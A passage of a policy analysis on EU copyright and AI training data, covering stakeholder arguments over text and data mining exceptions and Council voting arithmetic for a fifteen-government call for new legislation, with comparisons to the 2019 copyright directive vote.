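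Bitkom's argument is weakest where it describes the framework as "settled". Courts in Munich and Hamburg have given developers and authors different reasons for confidence, and the Court of Justice may decline to rule on whether Article 4 covers training. Developers already face uncertainty, and legislation is one of the few ways to end it. Bitkom would have a better case if it compared the uncertainty of a new law with the uncertainty of waiting through a decade of judgments.

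Not all rightsholders want to scrap the framework, either. News Media Europe (2026), which represents news publishers, told the Commission that the rules are robust but lack the guardrails and effective enforcement that AI makes necessary. That could mean keeping the mining exceptions unchanged and adding duties alongside them. Such a law would unsettle developers much less than one that rewrote Article 4.

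Bitkom's second objection is that copyright is territorial, and it warns against proposals that would apply EU copyright rules to training in other countries. But if legislators regulate only training inside the EU, developers can avoid the cost by training elsewhere, and European companies that stay will bear most of it. Rules that also cover training abroad may lead other countries to object that the EU is regulating conduct within their borders.

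One answer is to apply the duty to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. EU legislators have already moved towards this approach in a recital of the AI Act, which states that every provider on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever it trains its models. A recital guides interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself, so a new law would have to put the principle in an article.

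The territorial objection is also weaker against some kinds of payment than others. To require a licence for each copy made in a Californian data centre, the EU would have to claim authority over copying outside its territory, but a charge on a chatbot's answers to users in Lyon or Kraków would apply to a service supplied in Europe. The German model uses the second kind of payment, which is probably one of its attractions.

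*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels, makes a broader economic argument. Meta paid for the project and the result suits its interests, but the reasoning deserves an answer. Biga, an economist in Kraków, argues that talk of "balance" hides a trade-off, because easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and no rule can maximise both. In Biga's view, legislators should therefore ask how much economic growth they are willing to give up to strengthen creators' position.

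Biga prefers the opt-out to requiring developers to get permission for every work or presuming that they used protected material. He also thinks heavy restrictions would leave countries without AI models suited to their own language and culture. This would matter more to Romania or Czechia than to Ireland, because a developer can leave out most Czech books if they are expensive and still have a good product in English.

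His premise holds for a right to refuse but less clearly for a right to payment. When a novelist keeps her book out of a dataset, her gain is the developer's loss of access. If the law instead guarantees access and requires payment, the developer still gets the book, but its profit falls, and perhaps its investment too. How much they fall depends on the rate, which nobody has set. A low rate on commercial services might have very little effect on the development of Czech models.

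Biga also reassures creators that copyright still protects them when a trained system generates something. This is true of recognisable copies, so the author has a claim if a chatbot reproduces a chapter of the novel. But she ordinarily has no claim against a competent crime story in the same genre that sells for a tenth of the price, because copyright does not protect a genre or a general style. The rightsholders' complaint is largely about this kind of competition.

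The brief's argument could also support changing the law. Biga concedes that the opt-out yields less growth than an unrestricted mining exception would, and he wants clear standards for when a reservation is valid. A government that accepted his figures and cared mainly about growth might ask the Commission for a wider exception. One that cared about the opt-out might ask for a binding technical standard, which many authors would also welcome. Either government could have a reason to want legislation without having one to sign the German note.

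The two sides disagree sharply about proof. Biga considers a presumption of use a barrier to the industry. News Media Europe replies that publishers have no way to find out, let alone prove, that a model has ingested their articles. The European Parliament committee's narrower presumption could partly address both concerns, because a developer with good records could avoid it. Small developers would still have to pay for the record-keeping, and disclosing an entire dataset might reveal information that a company has good commercial reasons to keep secret.

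Publishers also base their case on democracy. News Media Europe says copyright is the most important safeguard for investment in independent journalism, and that the reason to invest disappears if copyright stops working. The argument is strongest for local or investigative reporting, which is expensive to produce and easy to summarise. It is weaker as a general defence of copyright reform, because newspapers lost much of their advertising to online platforms long before chatbots, and payment for AI use would not bring it back.

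Researchers and the open-access movement have a different worry. Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes standard licences for sharing work freely, has long supported allowing text and data mining for research. It also fears that authors and institutions will react to AI by closing off material that used to be open. In 2025, it began developing "CC signals", a way for people who share data to state how they want AI developers to reuse it and what they expect in return.

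New legislation could unintentionally affect university researchers. They often work with companies, so a duty aimed at commercial training might also apply to a joint project that relies on Article 3. Under a collective payment scheme, a collecting society might charge for articles that researchers had deliberately made free, then distribute the money to people who had not written them.

Legislators can deal with much of this by leaving Article 3 untouched and excluding openly licensed works from any charge. The rightsholders' public demands target commercial AI services, and GESAC complains about unauthorised and unpaid use, which does not describe the use of a freely licensed article. Cases that combine research and commercial use are harder, such as a model that a university trains for research and a company later sells. Legislators would have to specify when payment becomes due, and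 by then the developer may no longer be able to separate the free texts from the rest.

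## Votes: the 2019 directive and the coalition's arithmetic

If all fifteen governments behind the November note voted for the same proposal, it would very probably pass the Council, but without a vote to spare. If Germany abstained, it would fail. Germany's vote was also decisive in April 2019, when the Council last voted on a major copyright law. Two of the six known signatories, Poland and the Netherlands, voted against that law.

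### The vote of 15 April 2019

Nineteen of the EU's then twenty-eight states voted for the 2019 copyright directive, six voted against and three abstained. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the nineteen states' share of the EU's population at 71.26%. Adoption required sixteen states with 65% of the population, according to Agence Europe's *End of copyright saga, EU Council validates final text*. Agriculture ministers cast the votes because negotiators had already settled the text and any grouping of ministers can adopt a law for the whole Council.

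| Vote in April 2019 | Signed the November note | Likely signatories | Uncertain or probably absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Germany, France, Spain, Austria | Portugal, Greece, Slovakia, Croatia, Latvia | Romania, Czechia, Hungary, Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta |
| Against | Poland, Netherlands | – | Italy, Sweden, Finland, Luxembourg |
| Abstained | – | Estonia, Slovenia | Belgium |

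The nineteenth supporter was the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU.

A few large states could each have overturned the result, although it looks comfortable. Germany had about 16% of the EU's population at the time, so without its vote the share in favour would have dropped to about 55%. Opponents briefly hoped before the vote that Germany would abstain and so stop the directive, according to leistungsschutzrecht.info's *Council lets copyright reform pass* (2019), a page from a German campaign against the press publishers' right. Germany voted in favour and added a declaration that the aim should be to make upload filters largely unnecessary.

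Three months earlier, on 18 January 2019, Germany was reportedly one of eleven governments that rejected a compromise text, and the negotiators cancelled what was meant to be their final round of talks with the European Parliament. *No agreement on Copyright Directive text, final trilogue cancelled* (2019), published by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, lists the eleven as Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland, Slovenia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Croatia, Luxembourg and Portugal. France and Germany then settled a dispute over how far to exempt small platforms from the new duties. In April, Germany, Croatia and Portugal voted for the directive, and Belgium and Slovenia abstained.

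All eleven had presumably wanted some kind of copyright reform, or had at least let the negotiations run for more than two years. In January they were divided over the text, and a fairly technical change to it was enough to win back Germany.

Five of the six opponents explained their votes in a joint statement. SaveYourInternet, a campaign against the directive, attributes the statement to Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The five supported the directive's aims but considered the final text a step back for the EU's digital market. They said it failed to balance the interests of rightsholders against those of citizens and companies, risked holding back innovation, lacked legal clarity and might encroach on citizens' rights. Sweden also voted against the directive but did not join the statement. Estonia abstained and made its own statement.

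### Why Poland and the Netherlands could change sides

Article 17, which concerns platforms such as YouTube, was the most disputed part of the directive. If a user uploads a protected film without permission, the platform is liable unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. Critics expected platforms to comply by using automatic filters, which may also block a parody or quotation that the law allows.

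In May 2019, Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the part of Article 17 that requires platforms to keep unauthorised copyrighted works off their services. It argued that a platform of YouTube's size could comply only by filtering everything before publication, and that this would violate freedom of expression. In April 2022, the Court agreed that large platforms would have to use automatic tools and that this restricts expression, but it dismissed the case because it found the directive's safeguards sufficient. Under those safeguards, platforms may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and users must be able to challenge a block.

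A payment from AI developers to authors raises little concern about free expression, because no upload is removed when a developer owes money to a collecting society. A government that opposed Article 17 to protect free expression could therefore support the November note without contradicting itself. Poland's government had also changed by then, as Law and Justice, the party that brought the court case, lost power in December 2023.

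In 2019 governments voted on a finished directive that they would have to write into national law, whereas the culture ministers in November 2026 asked for legislation that did not yet exist. A Dutch or Polish minister who disliked the eventual proposal would have years to object.

However, some of the 2019 objections would also apply to an AI law. The five opponents worried about innovation, competitiveness and legal uncertainty, and Bitkom makes nearly the same points about reopening the copyright rules for AI. The free-expression argument could also return if the Commission took up the idea, listed in Denmark's 2025 paper, of making AI companies block certain prompts. A chatbot that refused every request to parody a famous novel would restrict expression much as a filter that blocks a parody on YouTube does.

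The Dutch position seems less secure than the Polish one. Poland tried to restrict AI training under its own law in 2024. The Netherlands has no comparable record, and its justice ministry, which is responsible for copyright, has not publicly backed the note.

### The thresholds

The Council needs fewer votes to request a law than to pass one. Under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can formally ask the Commission for a study or a proposal by a simple majority, which is fourteen member states, regardless of their size.

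The Council needs a qualified majority to pass a law that the Commission has proposed. At least 55% of member states, currently fifteen, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

| Decision | States | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the Commission formally for a proposal | 14 | No minimum |
| Pass a law proposed by the Commission | 15 | 65%, or 293.9 million people |
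| Block a law by population | 4 | More than 35%, or about 158.3 million people |
| Block a law by number of states | 13 | No minimum |

Because at least four states are needed to block a law, Germany, France and Italy cannot do so by themselves, even though they have almost 47% of the population. Any thirteen states can block a law, however small they are, because only fourteen would be left to support it.

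All these thresholds count votes in favour. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, although it is more polite.

The population figures come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which gives each member state's official figure for 2026. Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18%, Italy 13.19%, Spain 10.86% and Poland 8.29%. Romania is next with 4.21%.

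The Council has used Article 241 before, and it can lead to a proposal, though slowly. In November 2019 the Council asked the Commission for a study on new techniques for editing plant genes, and for a proposal if the study supported one. The study came out in April 2021 and the proposal in July 2023.

The November note was not a formal request, although the fifteen supporters would have the votes for one even if one government dropped out. To make a formal request, they would have to get a draft decision onto a Council agenda, normally after national ambassadors had examined it. Each government would then need an agreed position, which is harder to get than a culture minister's signature. Because the Commission was already working on a possible proposal, the supporters may have thought a formal request was not worth the effort.

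### The eleven, the fifteen and the thirteen

Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria have 266.1 million people between them, or 58.8% of the EU's population. They need another 27.8 million people to reach 65% and nine more states to reach fifteen.

The other nine signatories are unconfirmed, so any total for the fifteen depends on a guess. A cautious list would add the seven most likely candidates (Portugal, Greece, Slovakia, Croatia, Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia), plus Luxembourg and Malta. Neither Luxembourg nor Malta has publicly backed the initiative. They are included only because they are the two smallest states, which keeps the total as low as possible given the other seven.

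| Group | States | Share of population | Enough for a formal request? | Enough to pass a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six confirmed signatories | 6 | 58.8% | No | No |
| The eleven | 11 | 29–51% | No | No |
| The fifteen | 15 | 67.1% | Yes | Yes |
| The December thirteen | 13 | 27–88% | No | No |

The population range for the eleven states is based on the cautious list and assumes that France joined late. The eleven had 28.7% of the EU's population if the other late joiners were Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, and 51.3% if they were Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta. In either case, the group could do nothing formally until four more states joined that week, after which it could in theory pass a law.

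The reports establish only that Germany led the thirteen states of 3 December. The group's share of the EU population could therefore be anywhere from 26.6% (Germany and the twelve smallest states) to 88.4% (the thirteen largest). If the thirteen were the six confirmed signatories and the seven likely ones, they would have 66.8% of the population, which is enough for a qualified majority, but they would still be two states short.

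Any thirteen states can still block a law by number alone, so the fifteen can too. This may be their most reliable power, because they can agree to reject a proposal even if they disagree about what they want. If the Commission proposed a wider mining exception for AI developers, Germany, France, Austria and any fourth state would together have a large enough population to block it.

### If all fifteen vote for a proposal

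On the cautious list, a law passes with exactly fifteen states and 303.2 million people, 9.3 million more than it needs. The other twelve states have 33% of the population, which is too little to block it.

With no sixteenth vote, any of the fifteen states could defeat the law by withdrawing, which gives small states unusual power. Estonia has 0.3% of the EU's population, but its withdrawal would defeat the law just as France's would. Its government could ask for major concessions in return for its vote, such as an exemption for small national language models.

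Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Greece also each have a population larger than the 9.3 million margin, so losing any one of them would erase it. Another small state would make up for losing Estonia, but might not have enough people to make up for losing Greece.

The true share could be somewhat higher, at 69.3%, if Finland and Denmark took the last two places instead of Luxembourg and Malta. It could also be lower, because the seven likely signatories are not confirmed. If the nine unidentified states were the nine smallest available, the fifteen would have 63.2% of the population, about eight million people short of the 65% threshold. Replacing Malta with either Portugal or Greece would be enough to pass. This low case is improbable because Portugal led the first of these joint calls and co-wrote the second.

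### If Germany abstains

German governments are coalitions, and when their ministries cannot agree on a European law, Germany often abstains. This happens so often that people in Brussels call an abstention "the German vote".

If the Commission proposed a payment for AI output and Germany abstained because its economy ministry objected to the rate, the cautious list would fall to fourteen states with 48.6% of the EU population. The law would then have too few states and too little of the population behind it to pass. Those fourteen states could still make a formal Article 241 request without Germany, which assembled the coalition.

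Without Germany, the supporters would need other states with a combined population of about 74 million. Adding Italy and Romania would be enough, bringing the total to sixteen states and 66% of the EU population. Adding Italy and Belgium would bring it to 64.4%, just short of the required 65%. If Italy also stayed out, the supporters would need Romania and at least six of the ten other states outside the fifteen, including some that voted against the directive or abstained in 2019. Italy would therefore have the most bargaining power, probably followed by Romania, which has shown no interest in the subject.

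A German abstention is less likely than the row over Weimer's platform levy might suggest, because the federal government has since proposed its own payment model. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wants payment even when no particular work is recognisable in the AI's output, according to Cornelißen. But the government had not published its position paper by 28 November, so outsiders could not check how committed the other ministries were. If the Commission chose compulsory licences for training instead of the German model, the ministries might view the proposal differently and would have to agree on a new position.

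### If the largest absentee joins

Italy is probably the largest absentee, though it may already be among the fifteen. If it joined the states on the cautious list, sixteen governments with 80.2% of the population would support the law.

With Italy's support, Germany would be the only signatory that could stop the law alone. Estonia no longer could, because fifteen states would remain without it. France could not either, though the margin would be narrow, with the other states having 65.06% of the population. Germany's abstention would bring the share down to 61.8%, which is too low. Even with Finland and Denmark in place of Luxembourg and Malta, the share without Germany would be only 64.1%.

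| Scenario | States in favour | Share | Result | States that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen vote for | 15 | 67.1% | Passes | Any of the fifteen |
| Germany abstains | 14 | 48.6% | Fails | Germany, then Italy and Romania |
| Italy joins the fifteen | 16 | 80.2% | Passes | Germany |

If Italy has already signed, Romania is the largest state that has not, and the fifteen are in a much better position than the cautious list suggests. With both Italy and Romania in favour, the law could pass even if Germany abstained, since the fifteen states still in favour would have almost 66% of the population. Whether Italy has signed is therefore the most important unknown about the November note, because the Commission needs to know this to judge whether its proposal must be acceptable to Germany.

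Italy might demand major concessions for its support. Its parliament has written into national law that the text and data mining exceptions cover generative AI, and Italy voted against the 2019 directive partly because of the risk to innovation. It would probably prefer a proposal that kept the exceptions and added a payment to one that excluded generative AI from them. That might disappoint Spain, which wants a narrower reading of Article 4 and has 10.86% of the EU's population.

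### From a request to a text

These vote counts assume that all fifteen governments that asked for a law would vote for the same one. No proposal exists, so none of them has had to decide whether to support a specific text.

The German model is in effect a levy, and it would apply to any company that sells an AI model in the EU, including Mistral. If France voted against such a proposal while the other fourteen on the cautious list supported it, the share would drop to 51.9% and the law would fail. France might ask for a turnover threshold or an exemption for young companies, much as negotiators eased Article 17 for small platforms in 2019. This could win back France's vote, but it would reduce the money for authors and might annoy governments that want every developer to pay.

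A duty to obtain licences could lose the support of Poland and the Netherlands, which voted against the 2019 directive. The Deutscher Kulturrat, an umbrella organisation of German cultural associations, cites the German law that implemented the directive's Article 17 as a precedent for AI. That law obliges platforms to make their best efforts to get licences. The precedent may appeal to German rightsholders, but if Poland and the Netherlands withdrew over a similar duty for AI companies, thirteen states with 54.7% of the population would be left. Adding Italy would raise the share to 67.9%, but the law would still fail because only fourteen states would support it.

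The presumption of use is harder to predict. The draft summary of the Danish questionnaire shows only seven governments in favour and does not name them, so their share of the population cannot be calculated. A ministry without a position in 2025 may well have one by the time of a vote. MLex's *Make adjustments to AI copyright laws, EU governments say* (2025) reports that 21 governments answered at least some of the questions, so even the final version of the summary leaves out six states.

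For the novelist, the choice of measure matters more than the number of signatures, because only the levy might bring her money without a licensing deal or a lawsuit. Fifteen governments could all want authors to be paid and still disagree about which measure to support.

The 2019 opponents also remain close to a blocking minority. The nine states that voted against or abstained in 2019 now have 32.6% of the EU's population, up from 28.7% before the United Kingdom left. If the same nine refused to support an AI law, one more state as large as Portugal would be enough to block it. This coalition is rather artificial, since Poland, the Netherlands and probably Estonia and Slovenia have now asked for a law, but much depends on those four keeping to that position once they see a text.

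The Commission also has considerable power over the outcome, because the treaties normally require unanimity in the Council to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes. If the Commission proposed voluntary licensing and resisted adding a levy, fifteen states could not vote one in, but they could refuse to pass the proposal without one and hope that the Commission gave way. The Commission often accepts changes when the Council and the European Parliament agree on them, so Parliament's support would help.

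Parliament's support is likely but would also depend on the text. Parliament approved the 2019 directive by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Council of Ministers Approves Copyright Directive, Including Article 17 (13)*. Its March 2026 resolution on AI and copyright won a much larger majority, but members could vote for it without imposing a duty on anyone.

The country holding the Council presidency usually keeps negotiating until it has a majority, and states that expect to lose a vote often settle for an amendment. This is how the 2019 directive went from a failed compromise in January to adoption in April. The scenarios are therefore more useful for identifying which governments a presidency would have to satisfy than for predicting the final result.

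The exact margins will change. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) sets the official figures only until 31 December 2026, and the Council updates them every year. A proposal made in 2027 might not reach a final vote before 2029. By then, the thin margin by which the law would survive a French abstention could easily disappear, but Germany's share is unlikely to change enough to make its vote dispensable. Elections may matter more, because Spain, Italy, Poland and France are all due to hold national elections in 2027, and a new government might not keep a promise that a previous culture minister made in Brussels.
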